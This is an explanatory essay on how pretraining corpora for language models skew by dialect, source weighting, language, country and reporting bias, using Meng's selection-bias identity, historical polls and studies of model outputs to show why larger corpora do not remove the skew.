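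Filters also affect dialects differently. African American Language is a variety of English with its own grammar that many African Americans speak. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) used an automatic classifier to look for it in 12 open corpora. Some of their results are below.

| Corpus | Documents from Common Crawl | Documents classified as African American Language |
|---|---|---|
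| RedPajama-v2 (lightly filtered) | 100% | 0.18% |
| Dolma | 78% | 0.12% |
| C4 without its word filter | 100% | 0.11% |
| C4 | 100% | 0.07% |
| FineWeb | 100% | 0.03% |
| RedPajama | 88% | 0.007% |
| FineWeb-Edu | 100% | 0.0009% |

The two versions of C4 differ by a single filter, which drops pages that contain words from a block list. Judging by the counts, it removed 37% of the documents in African American Language but only 8% of all documents. Lecture notes from Stanford CS324, a course on large language models, give similar removal rates for C4: 42% for African American English, 32% for Hispanic-aligned English and 6.2% for White American English. Newer filters use trained models instead of word lists. Deas and colleagues tested 16 filters on web text, and 13 were still more likely to remove African American Language than mainstream white English.

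Even the small shares in the table are probably too high. When native speakers checked samples from C4, they found features of the dialect in fewer than half of the texts that the classifier had picked out. Many of the others were lists of search terms or rappers' names. They thought 51% of the texts with such features were unlikely to be by a native speaker, and most of those didn't seem to be by a human. Some were corporate social media posts that imitated the dialect. But African Americans also write a great deal of mainstream English, which the classifier doesn't count, so the table is a poor guide to their share of the authors.

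Removing duplicates also changes how often a statement appears in the training data. *FineWeb2* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2025) describes a multilingual corpus whose developers first reduce each group of near-identical documents to one. They then repeat some of the remaining documents up to ten times, depending on how often documents with the same original number of copies passed the filters. Pages with a moderate number of copies tend to get the most weight, while unique pages and those with very many copies get less. A press release on a thousand websites may therefore count only once, while a page with a few copies may count ten times.

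### Extra weight: WebText and GPT-3

The training mixtures OpenAI once published show how much a developer's choice of weights can matter. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019) describes WebText, the corpus of millions of web pages built for GPT-2. To find pages worth reading, the researchers selected those linked from Reddit posts that had earned at least three "karma", Reddit's measure of users' approval. The corpus contained the text of the linked pages and was almost entirely in English.

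GPT-3 was trained on WebText2, an expanded version of WebText, along with filtered Common Crawl pages, two collections of books and English Wikipedia. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) gives the size of each source and its weight in training, so we can calculate how much each was over- or under-weighted relative to its size.

| Source | Tokens available | Share of available tokens | Share of training | Over-weighting |
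|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl (filtered) | 410 billion | 82.2% | 60% | 0.7 |
| WebText2 | 19 billion | 3.8% | 22% | 5.8 |
| Books1 | 12 billion | 2.4% | 8% | 3.3 |
| Books2 | 55 billion | 11.0% | 8% | 0.7 |
| Wikipedia | 3 billion | 0.6% | 3% | 5.0 |

(The training shares add up to 101% because of rounding.)

A token from WebText2 therefore had about eight times the weight of a token from Common Crawl. The paper's figures are not quite consistent, because it also reports that training made 2.9 passes over WebText2, or 55 billion tokens. That is 18% of the 300 billion in the whole run, and it implies a ratio between six and seven. OpenAI deliberately gave WebText2 more weight, accepting some overfitting (learning the repeated text too closely) in return for text it considered better.

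Reddit's users also influenced the Common Crawl part. OpenAI trained a classifier to recognise pages that resembled its reference texts, including WebText, and favoured those pages when it cut 45 terabytes of compressed text to 570 gigabytes. A page that no Reddit user had linked to was therefore more likely to be included if it resembled pages they had linked to.

### Was Reddit a third of the training set?

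In the June 2026 interview, Huffman said that, according to OpenAI's last public research paper, Reddit was "about a third of their training set". He said the paper dated from the time of GPT-2 or GPT-3. Neither model's training data matches that figure, since pages linked from Reddit made up all of GPT-2's corpus and about a fifth of GPT-3's training mixture.

More importantly, WebText contains text from the pages that Reddit users linked to. If a user posts a link to a BBC article and others vote for it, WebText includes the article but not the users' comments. GPT-3's Common Crawl pages may have included some Reddit threads, but OpenAI didn't publish a figure. The early mixtures therefore support the claim that Reddit's users helped to choose the training text, but not the view of Ben Smith, one of Huffman's interviewers, that "the language of LLMs is largely the language of Reddit".

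Newer models may well have been trained on more of what Redditors write. Reddit signed a licensing deal with Google in February 2024, reportedly worth $60 million a year, and another with OpenAI that May. In June 2025 Reddit sued Anthropic, alleging that the company kept crawling the site after saying it had stopped. But Reddit's CEO, Steve Huffman, acknowledged that the AI companies don't tell Reddit how much of its text they use.

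### Mixtures since GPT-3

The leading laboratories no longer publish the makeup of their training data, so outsiders have to rely on indirect evidence. *Data Mixture Inference* (2024) uses tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens. Developers build a tokenizer's vocabulary by repeatedly merging the most frequent pair of symbols in a sample of text, so the order of the merges reveals what was in the sample. The method estimates that 39% of the sample for GPT-4o's tokenizer was non-English, compared with 3.2% for GPT-3.5's. However, developers may train the model itself on a different mix of text.

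Open corpora are easier to inspect. FineWeb comes entirely from Common Crawl. About three quarters of Dolma 3, which the Allen Institute for AI assembled for its Olmo 3 models, also comes from Common Crawl, and most of the rest is academic PDFs and code. The first Dolma included Reddit posts as a separate source, but they made up only about 3% of its 3 trillion tokens.

Developers still give favoured sources extra weight. *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano 2* (2025) describes a mixture of 13 categories, the largest of which is web crawl data in several quality grades. Training starts with a varied mix and moves to mainly high-quality sources, such as Wikipedia, after 60% of the run. *NeoMME* (2026) describes a model for document search rather than chat. Its training mixture gives FineWeb-Edu the largest weight of the web sources listed, at 16.8%, and samples English PDFs ten times as often as Chinese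 ones. The leading chatbots may use different proportions.

### Training data and search citations

Claims about Reddit's importance to AI often rest on a different statistic, how often assistants cite it. CJR's *Reddit Is Winning the AI Game* (2025) reports figures from the analytics platform Profound for August 2024 to June 2025. Google's AI Overviews and Perplexity cited Reddit more than any other site, and ChatGPT cited it second most.

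These citations come from retrieval, so they don't measure what the model learned in pretraining. A site that supplies a tiny share of the corpus can still appear in many answers because it ranks well in search. Conversely, a site that supplied a large share may rarely be cited if it has since blocked AI search tools. CJR blames Reddit's prominence in training data for a pizza recipe in which AI Overviews recommended glue, but AI Overviews summarises search results, so the Reddit joke more likely got in through retrieval.

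Removing a bad page from search results can immediately fix an error that came from that page, but an error in the model's weights remains until developers retrain the model.

### Languages and countries

About one person in five speaks English, but Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that half of the million most visited websites are mainly in English. Their list comes from users of Google's Chrome browser, so it undercounts Chinese sites. The training mixtures of some older models had an even larger share of English, about 93% for GPT-3 and 90% for Llama 2.

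Other languages, at the opposite extreme, have hardly any web text. FineWeb2 covers 1,868 combinations of language and script, excluding English, but only 203 of them have at least 10,000 documents. In 1,320 of the combinations, or about 70%, more than half of the documents come from websites connected with the Bible or Wikipedia. This is partly because the program that identifies languages was trained to recognize many of them from Bible translations, so it may miss other kinds of writing. A model trained on such documents would learn how translators render scripture and how a few volunteers write encyclopedia entries, but very little about what speakers of the language think of their government or eat for breakfast.

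Training data is also unbalanced within English. *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?* (Nayeem and Rafiei, 2026) compared 1,813 pairs of American and British forms, such as different spellings of the same word, in six pretraining corpora. American spellings made up 73 to 87% of the total, and American vocabulary 61 to 75%. In 21 post-training datasets, 76% of the forms were American.

Whether this is a skew depends on the population we compare it with. Nayeem and Rafiei test against an even split, but the United States has about five times as many people as the United Kingdom. If every American and Briton wrote the same amount, about 83% of the forms would be American, and most of these corpora would contain slightly too few American forms. But American English is clearly over-represented if we also count English speakers in India, Nigeria, Australia and the many other countries where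 British conventions are standard.

### Do the skews show up in answers?

Nayeem and Rafiei found that language models favor American English about as strongly as training corpora do. They asked ten models general questions and requested answers in English. An automatic measure of dialect classified 66 to 79% of the answers as American, compared with 72 to 80% for the corpora. When the researchers asked for British English, the American share fell to between 30 and 70%, depending on the model and the type of question. The models could therefore produce British English, but often didn't even when explicitly asked.

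*Location Not Found* (Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues, 2026) tested which country's answer a model gives when the user doesn't name a country. The researchers asked 32 models 44 questions whose answers depend on the country, such as the emergency telephone number or the legal drinking age, in 12 languages. In the 11 languages other than English, 50% of the responses gave the American answer. Some overlap is expected because countries can share an answer. Indonesia, for instance, has the same drinking age as the United States in the researchers' data. But such coincidences would account for only 26%.

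The models replaced the local answer with the American one in only 6.5% of responses. Asked in French when the constitution was signed, for example, a model gave the date of the American one. More often, in 17.5% of responses, the models gave the right local answer and added the American one unprompted. Asked in Korean for the international dialling code, a model gave the codes for both Korea and the United States. In another 8.7%, the question was in a language that several countries share, and the models chose an answer that also holds in the United States. One model answered a Spanish question about the emergency number with "911", which works in Mexico but is not the number in Spain.

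The corpus explains only part of the bias toward the United States. Mor-Lan and colleagues compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions and found that the tuned versions favoured the United States more in every model family. The tuned versions also listed more answers per question, and models whose lists grew more tended to show a larger increase in American bias (a correlation of 0.95). Post-training seems to teach models that covering several countries is helpful, and the country they most often add is the United States.

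Among countries that share a language, models favoured the larger ones, but much less than in proportion to population. The researchers scored each country so that 1 means equal treatment with the others. A country with ten times as many speakers as another scored only about 0.19 higher on average. Small countries in general therefore got more attention than their share of speakers, although Honduras and Bolivia got less than an equal share among Spanish-speaking countries. Population explained less than half of the variation. Spain and France, for example, were consistently over-represented.

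Naming the country removes the ambiguity, and the more capable models then usually answered correctly. But their mistakes were more likely than those of weaker models to be the American answer.

Such tests don't show which pages caused an answer, and no comparable test traces the politics of blocked news sites from the training data to a chatbot's answers. For language and country, though, the models' answers lean the same way as the training data.

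### When the writer is a machine

A growing share of the text in corpora is machine-written. Some of it is included by accident, as with the C4 documents above, which come from a 2019 crawl. People also publish machine-written text under their own names. Huffman says the most common "AI slop" on Reddit comes from ordinary users who paste in a post that an AI wrote for them, which Reddit allows. By a conservative estimate, machine-written text was rare across 51 Reddit communities between 2022 and 2024, but it reached 9% in some communities in some months. Such estimates depend on detection software, which can miss text that a person has edited, and the use of AI assistants has grown considerably since then.

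Developers also add such text on purpose. NVIDIA's training data for Nemotron Nano 2 includes synthetic web text and synthetic examples of general, scientific and programming tasks. This can help a model learn a skill, but it can also pass patterns in one model's output to the next, as may have happened with "serendipity".

Training repeatedly on machine-written text threatens rare content in two ways. One is chance. Suppose that one document in 10,000 mentions a rare disease, and a perfectly calibrated model generates 10,000 new documents. The probability that none of them mentions the disease is

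$$(1 - 0.0001)^{10{,}000} \approx 0.37$$

If the next model trains only on those documents, it can't learn about the disease, and neither can its successors. Other rare topics will become more common by chance, so the average share of a rare topic doesn't change. But the number of topics shrinks with each generation.

The other threat is sharpening, which happens even with unlimited text. Suppose the banana sentences are split 50/30/20 between yellow, green and brown, and each new model trains only on what the previous one generated at temperature 0.5. The share of "brown" falls from 20% to 10.5% in the first generation, 2.2% in the second and 0.06% in the third. By then the share of "yellow" is 98%.

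Fresh human text limits the damage. If 10% of each generation's corpus is machine-written and the rest keeps the original split, "brown" settles at about 19%. If half is machine-written, it settles at about 11%. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues, who named this process "model collapse", found a similar pattern in experiments published in *Nature* in 2024. They trained a series of small language models, each on the output of the one before, and performance got worse over the generations. Performance declined much less when they kept 10% of the original human text in the training data.

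## Why does a larger corpus not correct a skewed one?

Pretraining corpora contain trillions of tokens, and at that scale some errors average out. *Scaling Laws Revisited* (2025) analyses training labels that flip at random with probability $\eta$, and finds that the noise multiplies the effective number of examples by $(1-2\eta)^2$. If 10% of the labels are wrong, a million examples are as useful as 640,000 clean ones, and developers can compensate by collecting more.

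Selection bias doesn't average out as a corpus grows. If people with one view write more than people with another, collecting more text from the same people only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong number. The statistician Xiao-Li Meng derived an exact formula for this error in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)* (2018).

### Meng's identity

Take a population in which everyone has an answer to some question, and a sample that contains a share $f$ of them. The sample mean differs from the population mean by

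$$\bar G_n - \bar G_N = \rho \times \sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}} \times \sigma$$

- $\rho$ is the correlation, across the whole population, between being in the sample and the answer. It is zero if the two are unrelated, and positive if people with higher answers are more likely to be in the sample.
- $\sqrt{(1-f)/f}$ depends only on the share of the population in the sample. It is about 10 when $f$ is 1%, 4.4 at 5%, 1 at one half and 0 when the sample contains everyone.
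- $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the answers. For a yes/no question it is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, where $p$ is the share who would say yes, so it is largest (0.5) when opinion is evenly split.

To prove the identity, let $R$ be 1 for people in the sample and 0 for everyone else. The sample mean is the population average of $R \times G$ divided by $f$, and subtracting the population mean of $G$ leaves the covariance of $R$ and $G$ divided by $f$. That covariance is the correlation between $R$ and $G$ times their standard deviations, and the standard deviation of $R$ is $\sqrt{f(1-f)}$. The identity holds however people got into the sample, provided their recorded answers are true.

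Random sampling keeps $\rho$ close to zero. Its typical size is about one over the square root of the population, or 0.00008 for the people who voted in the 2016 US election. When people choose whether to respond, $\rho$ can be larger.

Enlarging a sample through the same process doesn't correct its skew. Suppose opinion is evenly split, and 0.95% of the people who would say yes respond, compared with 1.05% of those who would say no. The sample is then 47.5% yes. If a bigger effort raises the response rates to 9.5% and 10.5%, the sample is ten times as large and still 47.5% yes. In the identity, the middle term shrinks, but $\rho$ grows by exactly enough to cancel this.

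### What a large biased sample is worth

A random sample of $m$ people has a mean squared error of about $\sigma^2/m$, as long as it is a small part of the population. The squared error of the biased sample is $\rho^2\sigma^2(1-f)/f$. Setting the two equal gives the effective sample size, the number of randomly chosen people who would give an equally accurate estimate:

$$n_{\text{eff}} \approx \frac{f}{1-f} \times \frac{1}{\rho^2}$$

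Meng applies this formula to the polls before the 2016 election. He guesses that together they reached up to 1% of eligible voters, or about 2.3 million people. From a large survey of that election, he estimates a correlation of about −0.005 between responding and supporting Donald Trump. The formula gives an effective sample size of 0.0101/0.000025, or about 400 random respondents. This correlation corresponds to the gap between 0.95% and 1.05% in the example above. With a correlation of 0.05, even a sample of half the electorate, about 115 million people, would be equivalent to only 400 random respondents.

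The correlation can't be estimated from the sample alone, because everyone in it responded. For web text we therefore have to assume a value, and the following numbers are only an illustration. Suppose that 5% of a population writes about some question and the correlation is 0.05. The pooled view is then worth

$$\frac{0.05}{0.95} \times \frac{1}{0.05^2} \approx 21$$

random respondents. If opinion is evenly split, the error is 0.05 × 4.36 × 0.5, or about 11 percentage points, so the text suggests a split of 61 to 39. This happens if 6.1% of people on one side write and 3.9% of those on the other. In a country of 100 million people, there would be five million writers.

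That calculation counts each writer once, but a corpus gives more weight to people who write more. Meng's formula for weighted samples replaces $1-f$ with $1-f+CV^2$, where $CV$ is the standard deviation of the weights divided by their mean. If the most active quarter of writers produce 97% of the text, as on American Twitter, $CV^2$ is at least 2.8. If the correlation between how much people write and their answer is also 0.05, the error roughly doubles, to about 22 points.

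### The *Literary Digest* poll of 1936

In 1936 the American magazine *Literary Digest* mailed about ten million ballots asking people how they would vote for president, and almost 2.4 million came back. Its polls had correctly predicted the winner of every presidential election since 1916. This time, 1,293,669 respondents chose the Republican, Alfred Landon, and 972,897 chose President Franklin Roosevelt. The magazine published the figures "neither weighted, adjusted, nor interpreted", according to its report, reproduced on the website History Matters. Roosevelt won 62.5% of the two-party vote in the election, compared with 42.9% in the poll.

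About 45.6 million people voted, so the poll covered roughly 5% of them. Meng's identity gives a correlation of about 0.09 between returning a ballot and supporting Landon, and an effective sample size of six. The correlation of 0.05 assumed for web text is therefore well below the one in this poll.

Lusinchi (2012), in *"President" Landon and the 1936 Literary Digest Poll*, estimates that 13.7 of the poll's 19.6 points of error came from differences in who replied, and 5.9 from the mailing list. Nearly a third of Landon's supporters on the list returned their ballots, compared with a fifth of Roosevelt's. Textbooks usually blame the list, which came mostly from telephone directories and car registrations and so favoured the well-off. The estimates rest on a 1937 Gallup survey that included only 764 people who remembered getting a ballot, so the exact split is uncertain.

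The magazine's editors defended their list by pointing to three cities where they had polled between a third and all of the registered voters and got the same results as in the rest of the country. This suggests that reaching more people didn't help, because Landon's supporters were still more willing to reply. A web corpus has both problems, since crawlers miss some sites and many people never publish anything online.

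### The vaccine surveys of 2021

*Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three online surveys with official counts of American adults who had received a first dose of a COVID-19 vaccine.

| Survey | Responses | Overestimate in May 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi–Facebook | About 250,000 a week | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | About 75,000 every two weeks | 14 points |
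| Axios–Ipsos | About 1,000 per wave | 4 points |

They calculated that the Facebook survey's effective sample size in April was below 10. Even if the official counts were off by 5%, the overestimate would still be 14 to 20 points. The smallest survey recruited people by post and gave tablets to those without internet access. Its 95% confidence intervals contained the official figure in 10 of 11 waves. However, two of three other small or medium-sized surveys missed the official figure, so being small did not guarantee accuracy. The Facebook survey also ran in India, where *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2023) found it less accurate than a smaller designed survey.

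Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021), who ran the American survey, replied to an early draft of this critique in *Big data, big problems*. They accept that the survey overestimated vaccination but argue that its purpose was to track changes and compare places. A bias that is the same everywhere largely cancels in a comparison. A random sample would have needed nearly 4,000 people to rank the states by vaccination rate as accurately as the survey did on 27 March, and tens of thousands in some other weeks. They also point out that people may misreport whether they are vaccinated, so the total error isn't due only to who responded.

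Their defence has limits, because both big surveys also overestimated how fast vaccination was rising. But the argument may also apply to text. If the same kinds of people write about two subjects, a corpus may show which is more common even if it gets both frequencies wrong.

### Does bias grow with the sample?

Meng calls the problem the big data paradox: "The bigger the data, the surer we fool ourselves." Bradley and colleagues write that larger samples "compound" small biases. One objection is that a larger sample doesn't increase the bias. A survey of 250 people recruited the same way would be just as biased as one of 250,000.

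The researchers agree that the bias persists but does not grow as the sample gets larger. Random error shrinks, so the bias makes up a larger share of the total error. The table shows this for the sample that is 47.5% yes when the true figure is 50%. The margin of error is two standard errors, as in a typical poll.

| Sample size | Reported margin of error | Share of mean squared error due to bias | Chance that the margin includes the truth |
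|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±10 points | 20% | 93% |
| 1,000 | ±3.2 points | 71% | 66% |
| 10,000 | ±1 point | 96% | 0.1% |
| 2.3 million | ±0.07 points | Almost 100% | Practically zero |

The objection is therefore right about the bias, and the largest sample still has the smallest total error. The paradox concerns readers' confidence. They know that the small poll could be 10 points out, but the large one gives a figure that looks exact and is wrong by 2.5 points. Meng says this is a paradox only to our intuitions, not a mathematical contradiction.

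### Reweighting

Pollsters can correct some of the bias if they know who answered. Suppose 40% of men and 60% of women support a candidate, and a poll's respondents are 93% men. The raw result is 41%. If men make up 47% of voters, we can multiply each group's support by its true share and get 51%. The general formula is

$$\hat y = \frac{\sum_j N_j\, \hat y_j}{\sum_j N_j}$$

where $\hat y_j$ is the estimate for group $j$ and $N_j$ is the number of people in that group in the population.

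*Forecasting Elections with Non-Representative Polls* (Wang, Rothschild and colleagues, 2015) describes a poll of 345,858 people on Microsoft's Xbox gaming platform before the 2012 US election. Respondents were 93% male, and 65% were under 30, compared with 19% of voters. The raw answers pointed to a landslide for Mitt Romney, who lost. Wang and colleagues divided the electorate into 176,256 groups by sex, race, age, education, state, party, ideology and 2008 vote. The groups averaged only two respondents each, so the researchers used a statistical model that estimates support in sparse groups partly from similar ones. They then weighted the groups using 2008 exit polls. The day before the election, their estimate of Barack Obama's share was 0.6 percentage points from the result.

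The population figures don't have to be completely up to date. *The Mythical Swing Voter* (2014), which uses the same Xbox data, got nearly identical results whether it took those figures from 2008 or 2012 exit polls. But reweighting assumes that the people who answer are like those in their group who don't. Nobody can check this from the poll alone, and *Beyond subjective and objective in statistics* (2015) discusses the objection that margins of error from such opt-in polls therefore have no clear statistical meaning.

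The assumption can fail even when pollsters know something as relevant as how respondents voted in the previous election. The *Literary Digest* ballots asked people how they had voted in 1932, and Republicans were clearly over-represented. Chance, Kerr and Palmer, in *Taking the Next Step in Exploring the Literary Digest 1936 Poll*, reproduce an adjustment by Sharon Lohr and Michael Brick that corrects for this. With that adjustment, Roosevelt narrowly wins the electoral college, with 276 of 531 votes, but the popular vote is almost tied. He actually won the popular vote by more than 20 points, so Landon's supporters must still have been over-represented among people who had voted the same way in 1932.

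The vaccine surveys had a similar problem. The Facebook survey adjusted for age and sex but not for education or race, and it under-represented people without a college degree by nearly 20 points. The Census survey adjusted for education and race, but its estimate of vaccination was still more than 10 points too high in late May.

Web text is much harder to reweight than the Xbox poll, which recorded eight facts about each respondent. Many web pages don't even name an author. Reweighting can't correct for groups that write nothing, because there is no text from them to weight. The people who do write about a subject may also differ from others of the same age, sex and education. Cerina and Duch note in *Artificially Intelligent Opinion Polling* that people's choice of social media platform often depends directly on their political preferences. They say that simply pooling posts typically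 gives severely biased estimates, and they propose the same kind of reweighting as in the Xbox study.

Standard pretraining doesn't correct the skew. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that next-token prediction treats all training text equally, and the extra weight that developers give some sources isn't meant to match a population. Some developers choose sources to reduce harmful bias. *GPT-NL Public Corpus* (2026), for example, describes a Dutch-first corpus that leaves out Reddit and Common Crawl and uses mostly curated and moderated text. This changes whose writing is in the corpus, but people who write curated text aren't a cross-section of the public either.

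### A language model is not a simple average

Meng's identity describes the mean of one answer per person, whereas a model predicts the next token in a particular context. As the mixture formula shows, each context has its own set of authors, so the correlation varies with the context, and the bias can even change direction. A corpus therefore has no single effective sample size, and the figure of 21 doesn't measure how reliable a model's answers are.

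A model at temperature 0 also tends to give the most common answer instead of an average, and Meng notes that extending his measure beyond averages is an open problem. A skewed sample changes the most common answer only if the bias is large enough to put another answer ahead. With the numbers from the web illustration, a view held by 80% of people would make up at least 71% of the text, so the model would still give it. A view held by 55% could make up only 44%, and the model would then give the minority's answer every time.

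More text helps a model learn about rare subjects, and it can reduce the skew if it comes from people who were missing before. Another ten million posts by the same forum's users won't reduce the skew, but a much smaller collection of interviews with people who never post might. Meng recommends giving small, high-quality sources far more weight than their size suggests when combining sources to learn about a population. He uses "quality" to mean how closely the people in the data represent the population, which a filter for educational text doesn't measure.

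## Does the frequency of a thing in text match its frequency in the world?

A corpus with the same amount of writing from everyone in a country would have no selection bias, but it would still misrepresent how often things happen there, because people don't write about most events. A driver may write about a crash, but hardly anyone writes about the thousands of journeys that end without one. Gordon and Van Durme, in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (2013), call this reporting bias.

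Programs that collected general knowledge from text usually assumed that frequent statements are more likely to be true or typical. "Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition" (Gordon and Van Durme, 2013) tested this assumption using phrase counts from about a trillion words of web text from around 2006. "Murdered" appeared 2.8 million times and "breathed" 0.7 million times. "Was late" was 15 times as common as "was on time". "Won the race" was six times as common as "lost the race", although most races have at least as many losers as winners. Phrases like "my eyes" outnumbered phrases like "my spleen" by about 390 to one, though nearly everyone has both.

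Gordon and Van Durme give two reasons why the two frequencies differ. The first is the philosopher Paul Grice's maxim of quantity, which is that speakers should give as much information as the listener needs and no more. Nobody mentions "the man with two legs", because listeners assume it. The second is that people write about what interests them. When they report on a forest fire, they give the number of people killed but not the number of chipmunks. Even unusual facts can go unmentioned if they are trivial, such as a scratch on someone's left arm.

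### From events to mentions

Let $N_i$ be the number of times that events of kind $i$ happen, and $r_i$ the reporting rate, meaning the average number of times people write about each one. The number of mentions in text is then

$$T_i = N_i \, r_i$$

To compare two kinds of event in the world, we can rearrange this as

$$\frac{N_A}{N_B} = \frac{T_A}{T_B} \times \frac{r_B}{r_A}$$

Counting mentions gives only the first fraction on the right. The ratio of reporting rates has to come from somewhere else.

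Of the hundred banana sentences, 50 are about yellow bananas, 30 about green and 20 about brown. If each sentence reports the colour of one banana, we can estimate the real share of each colour by dividing its count by an assumed reporting rate and rescaling the results to 100%. These estimates depend heavily on the rates we assume.

| Assumption about reporting | Yellow bananas in the world | Green | Brown |
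|---|---|---|---|
| Writers mention all three equally readily | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| They mention green and brown ten times as readily as yellow | 91% | 5% | 4% |
| They mention green a tenth as readily as the others, because most green bananas are still on the plant | 14% | 81% | 5% |

All three worlds produce the same text, so collecting more sentences wouldn't help us choose a row. If our guess at the ratio of reporting rates is wrong by a factor of ten, our estimate of the real-world ratio will be wrong by the same factor.

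Real reporting rates can differ by far more than that. Gordon and Van Durme compared the number of crashes in the United States in 2006 with the number of times the web text mentioned crashes. The last column shows the ratio between the two.

| Vehicle | Crashes | Mentions | Mentions per crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 4,341,688 | 1,748,832 | 0.4 |
| Motorcycle | 101,474 | 269,158 | 2.7 |
| Plane | 83 | 603,933 | 7,276 |

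The web text also covers other years and countries, so the last column is useful only for comparing rows. By that measure, a plane crash gets about 18,000 times as many mentions as a car crash.

### Causes of death in the news

Deaths are a good test because governments count them. Our World in Data's *Does the news reflect what we die from?* (2025) compares US deaths from 15 causes in 2023 with coverage of those causes in the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the Fox News website. Heart disease and cancer caused 56% of these deaths but received 7% of the coverage. Homicide and terrorism received more than half. In the *New York Times*, homicide's share of coverage was 43 times its share of deaths, and terrorism's was over 18,000 times.

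According to the article's methodology notes (Acisu, 2025), the terrorism count includes articles about terrorism in conflicts, many of them presumably abroad, whereas the 16 deaths all occurred in the United States. The search terms for homicide are also broad, and include "shooting" and "assault". But these details are too small to explain the contrast with heart disease, and a search of more than 200 American news sources gave similar results.

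The three outlets have different politics but covered the causes of death in similar proportions. Their errors are correlated, so averaging their coverage would do little to remove the distortion. Our World in Data says the distortion arises because nearly 2,000 Americans die of heart disease every day, so another such day isn't news, and because readers prefer dramatic stories.

An older and larger dataset gives reporting rates for the formula. Isch's *Death in the news* compared deaths from 14 risks between 1999 and 2020 with articles from major American publishers. *How News Coverage Distorts America's Leading Causes of Death*, by Gardiner and Allan, puts the number of articles at 823,406. There was one article for every 323 deaths from heart disease and one for every three homicides, while terrorism had 36 articles for every death. A hundred articles on heart disease therefore correspond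 to 32,300 deaths, and a hundred on homicide to 300. Someone who had only those articles would think the two causes of death equally common. The reporting rates could be used to correct this mistake, but Isch needed the death counts to calculate them.

News coverage doesn't reliably show whether a cause of death is becoming more common, because reporting rates change over time. Isch found that changes in deaths accounted for only about 2% of the changes in coverage. Coverage roughly followed the number of deaths for Alzheimer's disease but not for cancer.

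Other genres have different reporting rates. *Hollywood's misrepresentation of death* (2024) compared deaths in films, as listed on a fan website, with American mortality statistics for 2021. Films strongly over-represented suicide and, to a lesser degree, accidents. They also over-represented men among deaths from nearly every major cause except suicide and accidents, where they over-represented women. A pretraining corpus mixes news and film summaries with medical pages, so we can't estimate the bias of the whole corpus from any one genre.

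People who read the news also judge risk from their own experience. Becker (2024) describes a study at the Technical University of Munich that found that deaths among people we know affect our sense of risk more than media coverage does. A model trained only on text has no such experience to weigh against the news.

### Colours, and whether larger models do better

Early tests of reporting bias in language models used colours. In *The World of an Octopus*, Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2021) asked people to rate how often each of 521 common objects appears in each of 11 colours, then compared the ratings with text and with models such as GPT-2 and RoBERTa. In Google's collection of digitised books, "green banana" was more than four times as common as "yellow banana". Writers put a colour before the noun 5.6% of the time for objects with one typical colour, such as carrots, and 20.3%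 of the time for objects that can be any colour, such as shirts, as Grice's maxim predicts. The models' colours matched the text better than they matched the human ratings.

Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, repeated the test with much larger models. They gave each model the words "It is known that most bananas have the color" and compared the probabilities of the 11 colours. These are the results for GPT-3 when the prompt included five worked examples:

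| Estimated size of model | Most typical colour correct | Correlation with human ratings | Correlation with text counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million parameters | 20.5% | 0.25 | 0.42 |
| 1.3 billion | 28.8% | 0.37 | 0.52 |
| 6.7 billion | 42.4% | 0.47 | 0.57 |
| 175 billion | 63.1% | 0.62 | 0.56 |

Guessing an object's colour by picking the one that appears most often next to its name in books would be correct for 36.3% of objects. As GPT-3 grew, it first came closer to these counts and then did much better than them. On objects with one typical colour, the largest version was correct 82.3% of the time, compared with 43.9% for the counts.

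This is consistent with the argument that a model learns text frequencies, because the comparison counted only pairs and triples of adjacent words. Liu and colleagues suggest that a larger model may draw on longer passages, or on words like "most". A writer states the typical colour after "most bananas are", but may mention a colour after "she peeled the" only if it is odd. The reporting rate therefore depends on the context, and a model that separates contexts well can give the typical answer when prompted for it. The books were also not the models' training data, so differences between the two may explain some of the gap.

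Text frequency still influences some newer models. *Faithful-Patchscopes* (2026) reports on colour bias in four Llama and Qwen models with one to eight billion parameters. The odds of a biased answer were 5.7 to 9.3 times as high when the gap in training frequency was one standard deviation larger. But the gap predicted individual cases only weakly. Using it to identify the biased case in a pair of one biased and one unbiased case worked about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

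Colour is also an easy case, because people do mention it, and a black shoe looks roughly as black as a black horse. In *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) studied what people leave out of image captions. They estimate that only 0.1% of captions in LAION, a collection of about two billion captioned web images, describe where one thing is relative to another, while 3.2% contain the word "black". Captions also rarely say what is absent from a picture or what happened before or after it. The researchers tested 32 models trained on different amounts of this data. Larger models and more data improved performance slightly on negation, but not on spatial relations or on before and after. Adding translated captions from other languages didn't help either, so the omissions don't seem to be peculiar to English speakers.

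Kamath and colleagues then changed the reporting rate directly by asking people to caption the same 100 photographs under different instructions. With the instructions from COCO, an existing image dataset, people mentioned what was absent in 2% of captions and described something before or after the scene in 2%. When they were explicitly asked for such information, the figures rose to 52% and 44%.

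The paper's title is slightly too strong, because several commercial models from 2024 scored above 90% on the spatial test. Without the training data, we can't tell whether the companies collected the missing descriptions or solved the problem another way. But the best of these models scored only 64.7% on negation.

### Impossible, unlikely and likely events

Models can also get the relative likelihood of events wrong. In *Event knowledge in large language models*, Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues (2022) tested whether five models gave a higher probability to the more plausible of two sentences. The models got 93 to 98% of pairs right when one event was impossible ("The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop bought the teacher"), but only 74 to 84% when one was merely unlikely ("The nanny tutored the boy" and "The boy tutored the nanny"). People's average ratings put 100% and 95% of these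 pairs in the right order, respectively.

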